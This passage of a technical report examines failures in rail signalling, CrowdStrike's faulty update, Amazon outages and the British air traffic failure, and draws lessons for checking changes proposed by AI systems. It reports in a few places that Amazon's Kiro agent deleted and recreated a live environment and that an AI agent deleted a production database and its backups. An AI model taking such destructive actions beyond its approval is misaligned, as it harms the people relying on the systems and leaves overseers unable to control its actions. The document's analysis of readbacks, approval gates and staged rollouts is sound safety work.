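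The automatic comparison and the signallers' check both depended on the stopped thread, so this was a common-cause failure. In the earlier two-gate formula, *c* was 1 for this fault, because whenever it stopped the upload it also defeated the check. At ten restarts a year, the line had been through at least 65 since 2011, but these had not revealed the problem because a successful upload does not test whether the check would catch a failed one.

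### How the design passed assessment

The written requirements said that the screen must always show the limits actually in force, but not that this information had to reach the screen by a different path from the upload. Ansaldo's engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and their colleagues in Spain developed the program. RAIB concludes that the Spanish team probably did not know that separate paths were needed.

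The omission carried through to testing. The hazard log, the project's list of dangers and safeguards, required the screen to agree with the radio block centre, but the test for this requirement did not check what would happen if part of the server's software failed. *Investigating Software Failures* (Brown, 2021), a presentation by an RAIB inspector, explains that developers work from requirements and are very unlikely to add a function that nobody has specified.

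Under European standards, a reusable product should have a generic product safety case, which is a documented argument that it meets a safety target under stated conditions. GEST didn't have one. Ansaldo relied on work for LGVEE, a French high-speed line between Paris and Strasbourg, and analysed only what was different for Wales. In its safety report, Ansaldo stated that the French version met the safety requirements but didn't mention that the French design was unfinished.

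A later change to that design would have prevented the failure in Wales. On the French line, track maintenance staff at another site enter the temporary limits. After every restart, signallers would have had to ask them to check the limits and unlock the radio block centre. To avoid this, engineers stored the limits in memory that survives a restart. Ansaldo could have made the same change in Wales but considered it unnecessary because it placed too much confidence in the signallers' check of the screen.

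Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent safety assessor, came close to finding the gap. It raised an objection in its most serious category because it had not seen an independent assessment of the correct version of GEST. Ansaldo replied that SNCF, the French state railway, had not required a product safety case, and sent SNCF's review of the whole LGVEE signalling system instead. The review had raised five issues about GEST, all of which had since been resolved. Lloyd's Register Rail accepted this response and closed its objection before the French system entered service.

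Network Rail's review panel might have asked for more evidence if the objection had stayed open. Network Rail had hired experienced contractors and set up expert groups, but it did not ask the groups or the assessor to examine GEST's detailed requirements critically. A separate body checked the signalling against European rules, but GEST was outside the part it had to assess in detail. As a result, none of the organisations that reviewed the project tested the assumption that the signallers' screen was independent of the upload.

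According to RAIB, a rigorous product safety case would probably have exposed the weakness. That seems likely, but a safety case based on the same incomplete requirements could also have missed it. Brown notes that independent assessors check samples chosen by risk rather than examining the design and code in depth. He also warns that commercial interests can bias safety cases towards showing that a product is safe. Assessors need the authority and time to ask what happens when each safeguard fails, as well as whether the required documents exist.

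### Repairing the system

Network Rail changed its procedures soon after the incident. At first, staff had to enter every speed limit by hand after a restart and send out a test train. Later they triggered a second restart and confirmed the upload with a data logger connected to the system's internal data lines. Maintenance staff also checked every day that trains were receiving the limits.

RAIB made five recommendations in 2019:

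- Network Rail should adopt a mandatory procedure for its own role when buying safety-critical software.
- Hitachi should review how it designs and validates such software.
- The railway industry should collect and share lessons from software failures.
- Network Rail and Hitachi should save the data needed for an investigation before it is lost.
- Hitachi should ensure that the correct limits are in place after a restart, to safety integrity level 4.

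The first led to RSSB's *Client Safety Assurance of High Integrity Software-Based Systems for Railway Applications* (2022), a standard from the British rail industry's safety body. In a letter from the rail regulator, Stewart (2020) reports that Hitachi had begun to analyse multiple failures and had tightened its process for reusing products accepted elsewhere. Stewart (2021) adds that Hitachi had written instructions for saving data before a restart.

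The technical repair took longer. Hitachi first planned it for December 2020, but Stewart (2024) reports that the new system has been in use since May 2022, more than four and a half years after the incident. The radio block centre now keeps temporary speed limits in memory that survives a restart, so GEST no longer has to resend them. Hitachi planned to reuse the French version of GEST for speed limits and keep the old Welsh version, on separate servers, only for displaying train information.

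Network Rail tested the new system and confirmed that the 2017 failure could not recur. The safety argument relies mainly on compliance with development standards, as assessed by a separate body. The tests were not a major part of it, because no practical set of tests can cover everything complex software might do. Gaps in the same kind of compliance evidence had let the original fault through, so the simpler design is the stronger reason for confidence, as it no longer depends on a successful upload and a human check after each restart.

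### Reading back what a device holds

A readback asks a device what it actually holds and compares the answer with what it should hold. The signallers' check was supposed to do this, but the answer came from an old copy in the terminal. Other sources gave the right answer:

| Source | What it showed after the restart | Depended on the Operation thread? |
|---|---|---|
| Signallers' screen | All seven limits in force | Yes |
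| Data logger on the internal lines | No temporary limits in the radio block centre | No |
| Recorders on the trains | No temporary limits received | No |
| Cab display, compared with the weekly notice | Temporary limits missing | No |

The data logger's record was available in the control centre, but nobody had to check it before letting trains run. The trains' own recorders gave stronger evidence because they also covered the radio link, but only after a train had run without the speed limits. A test train makes the same check at low speed.

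On HS1, the high-speed line between London and the Channel Tunnel, temporary speed limits are stored in the interlocking, which also guards against conflicting routes, according to the operator's account in Stewart (2023). When the control system restarts, it reads the complete state of the signalling equipment from the interlocking and uses it to rebuild the signallers' display. The display can still be wrong if the interlocking supplies false data, but it cannot keep showing what was there before the restart.

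Independent validation also needs separate software. The Cambrian system had two GEST servers, but they ran the same program, and the main server copied its database to the standby every five seconds. The standby protected against a broken machine, but not against a fault in the program or its data. During the recovery, technicians cleared one server's database and reconnected that server to the other, but the same "unknown exception" error appeared when they restarted it. A small separate program that read the radio block centre's contents and compared them with an approved list would have been more useful than a second copy of GEST.

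The data logger can show that a limit is missing on a particular night, but an independent assessor can notice years earlier that a display shares a fault with the upload. The assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, was a separate company, but it relied on a review that the French railway, SNCF, had carried out for a different project. It would have needed to examine the evidence for the Welsh system itself, or at least establish what SNCF had checked.

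### Checking changes from an AI system

A readback works the same way whether a person or an AI agent proposes the change. If an AI agent sends a new setting to a relay and the control server replies "accepted", the reply may mean only that the server received the command. A separate program should read the setting back from the relay and compare it with the approved value. The agent's own log is poor evidence that the relay has the approved setting, because it may record only what the agent intended to do.

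Sending out a test train is practical after ten or twelve restarts a year, but not after the hundreds of changes a day that an AI might make. Automatic readbacks can handle that volume, provided the program that compares the data doesn't rely on the program that sent the change.

But a readback cannot show whether the change was a good idea. The 30 km/h limit was correct, and the only problem was that trains did not receive it. An AI system might propose 50 km/h where people need a 30 km/h limit to cross safely, and an accurate readback would confirm that the equipment held 50. The acceptance criterion must also require a check of the proposed value against independent information about the crossing.

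Some methods for assessing conventional signalling software don't transfer well to machine learning either. Engineers can trace a safety requirement through the design of conventional software to a piece of code and a test, which is how RAIB found the missing requirement for separate paths. A draft amendment to the European railway software standard, reproduced in part in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, explains that a trained model learns its behaviour from data that may not cover every situation, so engineers cannot trace each requirement to a particular component. They can still use traditional methods on the gate and the readback program, which is a good reason to keep both separate from the AI model.

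The April 2026 draft adds guidance but no new technical requirements. It advises developers to record the versions of AI tools and their models, especially for cloud services that change over time. Lloyd's Register Rail had to ask whether it was looking at the right version of GEST. An operator using a cloud model would have to ask the same question whenever the supplier updated it, and might not know an update had happened.

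Generative AI can also write signalling software and its tests. If one model writes both from requirements that omit the separate data path, the software could pass every test and still have the Cambrian fault. Human teams made the same mistake, so using a different model is not enough if it works from the same requirements. Someone has to start from the hazard, a train that never receives its speed limit, and ask how the signallers would find out.

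Even a correct change can disappear after a restart, so one successful readback is not enough. The Cambrian speed limits had been missing for about 11 hours when a driver's report led to the discovery. A daily check would have found the problem sooner only if staff had happened to do it before the first train. The readback therefore has to follow every restart, before the system lets trains run again.

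## Software changes that went live without enough review: CrowdStrike and Amazon

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. AI had no part in that failure, but it played a part in two smaller incidents at Amazon. An AI coding tool made the change that took a cloud service offline in December 2025, and an engineer followed an AI tool's wrong advice in one of several outages of the shopping site in March 2026.

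None of these systems controls a grid or a railway, but suppliers update grid and rail equipment in much the same way. A readback would not have helped CrowdStrike's customers, because their computers held exactly the file the company had approved. Sending the file to a few hundred computers first would have exposed the fault almost at once. This method is much less likely to catch faults that appear only in rare conditions, which are more dangerous on a power grid.

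### How the faulty file passed its checks

CrowdStrike's Falcon software looks for signs of an attack on each computer. Its main program, the sensor, changes only when the company releases a new version. Between versions, CrowdStrike can respond quickly to new kinds of attack by sending out small files with new patterns for the sensor to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) classes these files as configuration data, not code, which makes them more like a new relay setting than a new controller program. Each sensor version went through Microsoft's certification tests, but those could cover only the pattern files that existed at the time.

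In February 2024, a new version let the sensor examine messages that Windows programs send each other. A definition file listed 21 fields of information about each message for use in patterns, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

Nothing went wrong for five months because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the value. One of the patterns sent on 19 July required a specific value there. The next time a Windows program sent a message, the sensor read memory past the end of a list of 20 entries while looking for the 21st, and crashed the computer.

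CrowdStrike had several opportunities to find the mismatch:

| Stage | Why the fault got through | What CrowdStrike changed |
|---|---|---|
| Building the sensor | No check compared the fields in the definition with those in the code | The build software now compares them |
| Testing the new feature | All 12 automatic test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field | Tests now try a specific value in every field |
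| Stress test | It used a pattern that matched any value | Every new pattern is now tested, not just the first of its type |
| Content Validator, the gate for new files | It assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values | It rejects patterns that use more fields than the sensor supplies |
| Running the sensor | It did not check the length of the list before reading from it | It checks the length, and the code now supplies all 21 values |
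| Release | The file did not go out in stages | New patterns go to small groups first |

The Content Validator found that the file matched the definition, but the definition was wrong about the sensor, just as the network model in the earlier example was wrong about the line. The tests also missed the error, and more tests with wildcards would not have caught it. Loading the actual file on one ordinary computer would have revealed it.

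CrowdStrike also hired two outside security companies to review the sensor's code and its quality checks. Customers can now choose when and where they receive new pattern files.

### Why so many computers failed at once

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the file went out at 4:09 a.m. UTC on a Friday. The company had reason to send such files quickly, because a pattern for a new attack protects nobody until it is released. But an hour's trial on a few hundred computers would have been a small delay, and this fault appeared under ordinary conditions.

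A crashed computer could not simply download a corrected file, because the sensor's driver loads early when Windows starts and crashed the computer again after each restart. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems were caught in such loops. By 29 July, ten days after the outage began, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online again.

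Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* lists airlines, banks and healthcare among the services affected. Airlines need working computers to check in passengers and assign crews, so a fault in security software can disrupt a transport network without affecting the equipment that keeps aircraft apart.

### What Amazon's AI tools did

Kiro is an AI coding tool that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, launched in July 2025. It can carry out changes as well as suggest them. According to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, engineers let Kiro make some changes in mid-December, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This caused a 13-hour interruption to AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on cloud services.

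The Decoder reports that the outage affected one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. Amazon told the newspaper that no other service failed and that no customers contacted it about the interruption.

The outage was minor, but the same gap in approval could do far more damage in a control system. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the same permissions as the engineer. The newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, reported that engineers normally needed a second person's approval for such changes but did not need it in this case.

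Amazon blames human error in the access settings. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon calls AI's involvement a coincidence and argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It also says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools.

Amazon is right to blame the permissions, since a tool with narrower ones could not have deleted the environment. But Kiro also chose a drastic way to make the change, and Amazon's statements do not make clear why, or whether anybody saw the plan beforehand. An engineer with the same permissions could have done the same thing, though most would probably hesitate before deleting a live system. Fixing the permissions first still makes sense, because software can enforce them, as the gate did on the simulated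 Greek grid.

The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving an AI tool. Amazon calls the claim that this incident affected AWS "entirely false". GeekWire notes that, according to the newspaper, Amazon had acknowledged a second incident. Amazon said no customer-facing AWS service was affected, so the dispute may be partly about what counts as affecting AWS.

The outages in March 2026 were more serious. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week. One lasted six hours and kept customers from paying, seeing prices or opening their accounts. An internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. According to the Financial Times, which saw both versions, the reference was deleted before managers met to discuss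 the outages.

In a second correction, Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon adds that its systems let the engineer's mistake have a wider effect than it should have.

An AI tool that relies on an outdated wiki can give wrong advice, much as a gate that relies on a wrong line rating can make a wrong decision, so a useful check would have compared the tool's advice with the current state of the system.

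### The approval rules that followed

After the December incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which customers use. Accounts differ on what changed after March. Press reports, including *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), described a rule requiring senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes, but Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

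Amazon seems to have tightened the rules for changes in general. In internal documents, it promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports that about 120,000 orders were lost on 2 March.

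These accounts are compatible if the reset applied to every change to those systems, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it. That would also be better than a rule covering only AI-assisted changes, because an engineer may not mention that an idea came from an AI tool, and a reviewer cannot easily tell.

In some of the failures, engineers had bypassed a requirement for two people to authorise a change, or no such requirement existed, according to *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*. A deployment system that refuses any change without two recorded approvals would prevent this. Amazon's documents mention plans for longer-term safeguards, some based on fixed rules and some on AI agents.

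Reviewers also need time to read what they approve. Woodruff argues in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (2026) that AI tools have multiplied the amount of code while people read no faster. Suppose a team of eight engineers spends 40 hours a week on reviews. If AI tools triple the team's output, equally careful reviews would take 120 hours, and the team will be tempted to skim.

Woodruff also cites CodeRabbit's comparison of 470 open-source changes, which found an average of 10.83 issues in AI-generated changes and 6.45 in human ones. AI-generated changes are often longer, so the higher count does not prove that the code is worse line by line, but reviewers still have more problems to find per change. Woodruff concedes that nobody has traced any of the large outages of November 2026 to AI-written code.

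### How a staged rollout works

A staged rollout limits the damage from a fault that every reviewer and test has missed. In CrowdStrike's new procedure, which is typical, a pattern file goes first to a small test group, called a canary, and then to successively larger groups, called rings. After each step, the company collects data for a period it calls bake-in time, then widens the release or rolls it back.

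A company with a million devices might update 1,000 of them, then 10,000, then 100,000, and then the rest. Each group should include the different models, locations and uses in the whole fleet. Updating a thousand identical devices in the supplier's own offices would reveal little about how the update would affect the others.

The waiting time has to be long enough for the devices to do their normal work. A few minutes would have been enough for CrowdStrike's file. A solar inverter, which converts the current from solar panels for the grid, needs at least a few sunny middays. Even a month of waiting in December won't show how it behaves at full output in June.

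Engineers should set the stop conditions before the rollout begins, when nobody is under pressure to finish it. The rollout might stop, for example, if updated devices go offline twice as often as similar devices still running the old version. Missing data also has to count as a problem, because a crashed computer cannot report the crash. The measure must also be sensitive enough to detect small faults. The number of CrowdStrike sensors online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so a fault that took 0.5% of them offline would not stand out in that figure alone.

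Rollback returns devices to the previous version, and it works only if they can still receive or find that version. A kill switch can stop the rollout, but it doesn't fix devices that already crash on startup. One solution is for each device to keep the old version and load it automatically if the new one fails to start.

The old copy must also be stored where the proposer of the change cannot access it. Woodruff describes an AI agent that, in April 2026, deleted a startup's production database and all its backups in nine seconds with a single command.

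### How much a small stage can reveal

Let *q* be the probability that an updated device shows a fault on any one day. If faults appear independently, the probability that at least one of *n* devices shows it within *t* days is

1 − (1 − *q*)^(*nt*)

The product *nt* is the number of device-days. Suppose a company updates 1,000 devices and waits three days, which gives 3,000 device-days. For a common fault that appears in one device in 1,000 each day, *q* is 0.001 and the probability of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. For a rare fault that appears in one device in a million each day, the probability is only 0.3%.

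To have a 95% chance of finding the rare fault, the company would need about 3 million device-days, such as 1,000 devices for more than eight years or 100,000 devices for a month. A small first stage is therefore good at finding common faults, but finding rare ones probably requires a large stage or a long wait.

The formula is also somewhat optimistic because a fault can appear without anybody recognising it. Suppose one device in 1,000 goes offline each day for ordinary reasons, and the common fault doubles that number. Over three days, the company should expect six of its 1,000 updated devices to go offline instead of three. Six or more would go offline about 8% of the time even without a fault, so this is weak evidence that there is one. With 10,000 updated devices, the company should expect 60 to go offline instead of 30, which would almost never happen without a fault.

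### Faults that wait for rare conditions

The formula fails badly when every device depends on the same outside event. Suppose new inverter software has an error that disconnects the inverter whenever the grid's frequency falls unusually low, and the frequency falls that low on one day in 500. Averaged over time, each inverter has a *q* of 0.002. For 60,000 inverters, the formula gives a probability of almost 100% that the fault will appear on the first day.

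In reality, all the inverters on the grid experience the same frequency. On 499 days out of 500, none of them shows the fault, and on the remaining day they all do. The number of devices no longer matters. If *r* is the probability of the rare condition on any one day, the probability of finding the fault is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*

With *r* = 1/500 and a seven-week rollout, this is about 9%. Reaching 95% would take about four years. The rollout will therefore probably finish without a problem, and the next deep fall in frequency will then disconnect every inverter with the new software. The loss of a large power station may cause that fall, so the inverters would disconnect just when the grid most needed their power.

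Microsoft had a similar failure in November 2026. Woodruff reports that Microsoft said AI agents played no part in it. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, explains that the company had updated the servers through which customers reach its email and office services. The update passed its load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. But the tests had focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the fault was worse on machines with more cores.

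Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) names three conditions that together triggered the fault on 12 November. Maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the email servers, and North American traffic was at its peak. Without the fault, the servers could have handled this combination. (The preliminary report had blamed the missing capacity, nearly 14%, on an unrelated problem the day before.)

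When a server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the others, which then failed too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. In a cascading outage, power lines overload one another in a similar way. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), customers had problems for almost 24 hours.

Microsoft had the usual tools for staged releases and rollback, but these could not quickly undo a change several months old, so engineers had to write a new update to restore the old behaviour. Meanwhile, waiting traffic overwhelmed servers again as soon as they came back online. A longer bake-in period would hardly have helped, since the whole fleet had already run the update for more than three months.

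The better way to find such a fault is to create the rare condition deliberately. A laboratory can connect one inverter to an artificial supply, lower the frequency and see within minutes whether the inverter disconnects. That test would reveal more about the fault than seven weeks of operation on 60,000 roofs. But testing works only for conditions that somebody thinks to test, and a combination like Microsoft's is easy to miss.

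### Updating solar inverters without endangering the grid

Manufacturers can already change large numbers of inverters over the internet. In 2015, for example, home solar inverters in Hawaii were reset remotely, without the use of AI. A wrong setting would have spread just as quickly, and an island grid can't draw power from neighbouring grids.

Continental Europe's far larger grid keeps enough fast reserve to withstand the sudden loss of 3,000 MW, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. This figure, called the reference loss, equals the full output of 600,000 home inverters at 5 kW each. A manufacturer with 2 million such inverters controls up to 10,000 MW, so a faulty update sent to all of them on a sunny day could cut generation by more than three times the reference loss.

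Each stage should therefore put much less than 3,000 MW at risk. A power station might fail on the same day, and other manufacturers might be updating their inverters too. Ten manufacturers that each put 300 MW at risk would together reach the limit, so someone has to coordinate their updates. The following plan keeps each stage to 300 MW or less. The last two columns use the first formula, with *q* at one in 1,000 for the common fault and one in a million for the rare one.

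| Inverters updated | Output at risk | Waiting time | Chance of seeing the common fault | Chance of seeing the rare fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 MW | 1 week | 75% | 0.1% |
| 6,000 | 30 MW | 2 weeks | Almost 100% | 8% |
| 60,000 | 300 MW | 4 weeks | Almost 100% | 81% |

If all three stages go well, the manufacturer could update the remaining inverters in 33 days, at one batch of 60,000 a day. Each batch should be spread over a wide area, because losing 300 MW in one city could cause local problems even when the continental grid has plenty of reserve.

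These limits protect the grid from a fault that shows up soon after installation. They do little against a fault that appears only under a rare condition, because every inverter already running the new version then adds to the output at risk. In this plan, that total passes 3,000 MW after nine of the 33 daily batches.

To stay below the limit permanently, the manufacturer would have to divide its 10,000 MW among at least four software versions. This is expensive because engineers would have to maintain all four and fix security holes in each. It also works only if the versions don't share the faulty code, which is the same common-cause problem as in the two-gate formula. Any large fleet that runs one version, including driverless cars such as Waymo's, has the same weakness.

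The choice is harder for security updates, because waiting seven weeks is also a risk if attackers can exploit a flaw in the old software to switch off all 2 million inverters. The manufacturer could reasonably shorten the waits in that case, but it should not skip the first stage, because an update meant to protect against attacks can itself cause failures, as CrowdStrike's did.

An AI system that frequently proposes new settings would strain this process further. If it proposed one set a day and each set took seven weeks to pass through the three stages, 49 sets would be on trial at once. Engineers could hardly tell which set had caused a problem, and no group of inverters would keep the same settings long enough to test them. The operator would have to combine the proposals into a few releases a year, or let the AI adjust settings only within ranges that engineers had already tested at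 both ends and in combination.

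## The British air traffic failure of August 2023

On the morning of 28 August 2023, a program that prepares flight plans for British air traffic controllers received a valid plan that it could not process and shut itself down. The backup did the same within seconds. The failure, which did not involve AI, stopped automatic processing for almost six hours on a busy public holiday and affected more than 700,000 passengers.

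This failure was a false rejection of a valid flight plan, unlike CrowdStrike's false acceptance of a faulty file. When the program shut down, it also stopped accepting all other plans.

### Two places called DVL

Airlines flying in Europe file their flight plans with Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across the continent. Its system checks each plan, adds further waypoints (named positions) along the route, and sends the result to every country that needs it. In Britain the plan goes to NATS, where a program called FPRSA-R picks out the British part of the route. A separate flight data system then shows that part to controllers.

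The flight that triggered the failure was going from Los Angeles to Paris. For the last stretch, the airline's plan named an air route without listing all its waypoints, which the rules allow. Eurocontrol's system added the missing ones. The final investigation report by NATS reproduces both versions of the plan. The table shows the relevant waypoints, with expected times converted to British time.

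| Waypoint | Expected time | In the airline's plan | In Eurocontrol's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVL (Devil's Lake, North Dakota) | 06:38 | Yes | Yes |
| APSOV (entry to British airspace) | 12:32 | Yes | Yes |
| SITET (exit from British airspace) | 13:30 | No | Yes |
| ETRAT | 13:33 | No | Yes |
| DVL (Deauville, France) | 13:36 | No | Yes |

The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a four-member panel wrote for Britain's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), explains what FPRSA-R did with them. The system found the entry point, APSOV, and then looked for the exit point, SITET, in the airline's plan. It found neither SITET nor the next waypoint, ETRAT, so it tried DVL, meaning Deauville, and found a match. But the DVL in the airline's plan was Devil's Lake, about 4,000 nautical miles away. On this reading, the aircraft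 would leave British airspace almost six hours before entering it.

Eurocontrol's system accepted the plan because it followed the filing rules. FPRSA-R also had to extract a possible route through Britain, and before takeoff no one had tested whether the plan allowed this. An aircraft needs only Eurocontrol's acceptance and local controllers' approval to depart. This one was due to leave at about 4 a.m. British time, and FPRSA-R received its plan at 8:32, four hours before the aircraft was due in British airspace. By then the flight was already on its way, so refusing the plan could only leave controllers without information about it.

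Eurocontrol could test every plan against the needs of every national program, but it would have to track every change to those programs. It is more practical to require the receiving program to handle any plan that the sending system may legitimately accept, even if it does so only by referring the plan to a person. Renaming waypoints would remove this trigger but would not fix other mismatches. It would also take a while, because the CAA panel cites an estimate that more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a name with another.

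### The check that disappeared

NATS had foreseen the problem of duplicate names. Its design guide described a search that would have ignored the first DVL, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, left that step out when it wrote the software in 2018.

The 2018 version had a second safeguard, which NATS didn't know about. It detected any plan whose route made no sense, passed that plan to staff for manual processing and carried on with the others. In 2021 Frequentis Comsoft rewrote much of the program to handle a change to Scottish airspace, and the new version lacked this check. NATS discovered the loss only in June 2024, when an engineer ran the old software with the flight plan from August 2023.

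The new version had successfully handled more than 400,000 test plans, some of them with duplicate waypoints. But the failure needed six conditions at once, including duplicates on both sides of British airspace and an exit point missing from the airline's plan. NATS puts the frequency at about one in 15 million plans. At that rate, the chance that 400,000 ordinary plans would include such a case is

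1 − (1 − 1/15,000,000)^400,000 ≈ 2.6%

A staged rollout would have had much the same difficulty. A single test flight plan with the exit before the entry would have exposed the missing check, but somebody had to think of writing one. Comparing how the old and new programs responded to deliberately absurd flight plans might also have exposed it, even though NATS did not know about it.

According to the CAA panel, the regulator did not audit the 2021 change because it thought a significant safety risk unlikely. That judgement was correct about safety, but software that stops safely can still cause major disruption. The panel recommended that the regulator also consider lost capacity when it chooses which systems to audit.

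### Why the backup stopped as well

NATS kept the main and backup systems in separate rooms with separate power supplies and data feeds, but both ran the same software on the same kind of hardware. When the main system stopped, the backup took over, received the same flight plan and failed in the same way. Both had stopped less than 20 seconds after the plan arrived. In the two-gate formula, *c* was 1 for this fault, as it was on the Cambrian Coast line.

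NATS and Frequentis Comsoft told the panel that the backup was meant mainly for hardware failures. NATS pays for different software in its radio and radar systems, where a failure is more dangerous. It considers the cost of developing and approving a second program the main obstacle to doing the same elsewhere. Neither company knew of any air traffic provider that used different software for its flight plan backup.

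One cheaper option was to use the 2018 version as the backup. It would not have failed on this flight plan, but engineers had rewritten it because the airspace was changing. A better option, also cheaper, would have been to withhold from the backup whatever input had just stopped the main system. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have done this.

### Four hours to find one message

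The flight plan reached FPRSA-R through a message switch, which kept each plan in a queue until FPRSA-R confirmed processing it. FPRSA-R stopped before confirming this one, so whenever engineers restarted the program and the connection came back, the switch sent the same plan again and the program stopped again.

Staff had created a "pause queue" to hold back new messages, but the bad flight plan was already in another queue. Believing that the switch was sending nothing, they ruled out a single bad plan and looked for a more complicated fault inside FPRSA-R. The log did not identify the plan in a form that NATS engineers could read.

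| Time | Repair | Limit on flights |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems stop | None |
| 08:59 | On-site engineers try to restart the software | None |
| 10:12 | An on-call specialist agrees to come in | None |
| 11:00 | The specialist is still travelling | 360 an hour |
| 11:47 | The specialist arrives, and full restarts fail | 360 an hour |
| 12:39 | NATS contacts the supplier | 60 an hour (from 12:30) |
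| 12:58 | The supplier has the bad plan isolated | 60 an hour |
| 13:00 | Engineers begin restoring the system | 30 an hour |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | 30 an hour |
| 15:24 to 18:03 | | Lifted in stages |

The supplier found a solution in less than half an hour, and NATS accepts that calling sooner would probably have shortened the outage. Automatic processing returned 1 hour and 48 minutes after the call. At that pace, NATS would have had to call by 8:57, only 25 minutes after the failure, to restore the system before Eurocontrol announced the first limits at 10:45. A call at 9:30 might have restored it by about 11:18 and avoided the harshest limits, assuming that the supplier could have worked as fast without the tests that NATS engineers had already done.

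### What people could process by hand

FPRSA-R handles 700 to 800 flight plans in a normal busy hour, with peaks of about 900. According to the CAA panel, staff could enter about 60 an hour by hand. They had seven terminals, but all the incoming data came from a single printer, and they had to convert the data from one format to another. The control centre at Prestwick in Scotland also had terminals, but its staff were trained only to make small corrections.

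The flight data system always holds the next four hours of plans, which gave NATS some time. But the stored plans become less accurate every minute as aircraft change speed, height or route. Staff therefore used their limited capacity mainly to enter updates for aircraft already in the air. NATS estimates that manual entry can keep up for only about two hours, and that a larger store would mostly add outdated plans.

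If NATS had let traffic continue normally, a backlog would have built up. Let *a* be the number of plans that arrive each hour, *m* the number that staff can enter, and *t* the length of the outage in hours. The backlog is then

*B* = (*a* − *m*) · *t*

With 800 plans arriving each hour, 60 entered by hand and an outage of 5 hours and 55 minutes, *B* is almost 4,400. Staff would need 73 hours to clear it, even if no new plan arrived in that time. (Corrections to old plans would make it worse.)

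Judging by its speed after the repair, the program could have cleared 4,400 plans in about 25 minutes. NATS (2023) writes in its preliminary report that the repaired FPRSA-R processed the next four hours of plans in about nine minutes. Even if cancellations had cut those plans to 1,600, half the usual number, that is almost 180 a minute.

In practice NATS prevented this backlog by limiting departures, so the queue formed at the airports. A passenger queue clears much more slowly. Suppose an aircraft has 180 seats and flights are normally 90% full. A cancelled flight strands 162 people, and each later flight has 18 free seats, so it takes nine flights to carry them all. About 300,000 people had their flights cancelled, and some did not complete their journeys until the following weekend.

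The limits also had to start well before the stored plans ran out, because they could hold back aircraft on the ground in and around Europe but not those already flying or departing from farther away. NATS staff exempted 365 flights from the limits that they judged controllers could handle safely.

By the end of the day, 5,592 flights had operated in British airspace, compared with a forecast of 7,536. NATS counted 575 delayed flights, with an average delay of almost two hours. About 95,000 passengers had delays of more than three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter ones.

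### What makes a kill switch usable

FPRSA-R could trigger its own kill switch. This is reasonable for a program that works faster than anyone can watch, but here any airline could trigger the switch by accident by filing a flight plan that met the six conditions, and somebody who understood the fault could have done so on purpose. An automatic trigger should respond to evidence that the program is unsafe, and one strange input is weak evidence of that.

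The limits on traffic were a separate stop, controlled by people. Supervisors met at 10:00 to decide how far to cut traffic and tightened the limits in steps as their information got worse. They could also let individual flights through. Their response was slower than the program's but more precise.

The program also stopped much faster than this danger required. The aircraft was four hours away, so a few minutes' delay would have done no harm. A delay could have mattered if FPRSA-R had been producing errors in urgent updates for aircraft close to Britain, which is an argument for treating those updates differently from messages about distant aircraft.

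A kill switch must also leave the system in a state that people can restart. This one cut FPRSA-R off from the flight data system, so no impossible route reached a controller, but it left the bad plan at the front of the queue, where it would cause the next failure. The standard tool for controlling NATS systems did not work on FPRSA-R when both copies had stopped, although engineers had another way to access it. A later restart took longer because the server they started first had no copy of the password database. These problems are easy to miss unless someone rehearses stopping and restarting the whole chain while messages are still arriving.

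People outside the control room also have to know about the stop. NATS gave airlines no general warning until the announcement at 10:45, and some smaller airports first heard about the failure from the news. NATS worried that early warnings might cause unnecessary disruption, but most airlines and airports told the panel they would accept some false alarms. Without a reliable estimate of when the system would be repaired, airlines cancelled so many flights that controllers had spare capacity that evening. At 8:30 p.m. Gatwick expected four arrivals an hour instead of about 20.

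The most important factor is how much of an automated system's work staff can take over when it fails. Swissgrid's operators could probably take over all the Autopilot's decisions for a while, but NATS staff could replace less than a tenth of FPRSA-R's work. An AI system that let a control room make ten times as many changes would create the same gap, because staff working without it could handle only a tenth of the new load, even if they had lost no skill. Operators should know what fraction of the work staff could do manually before they depend on the extra capacity.

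### Setting aside the one bad plan

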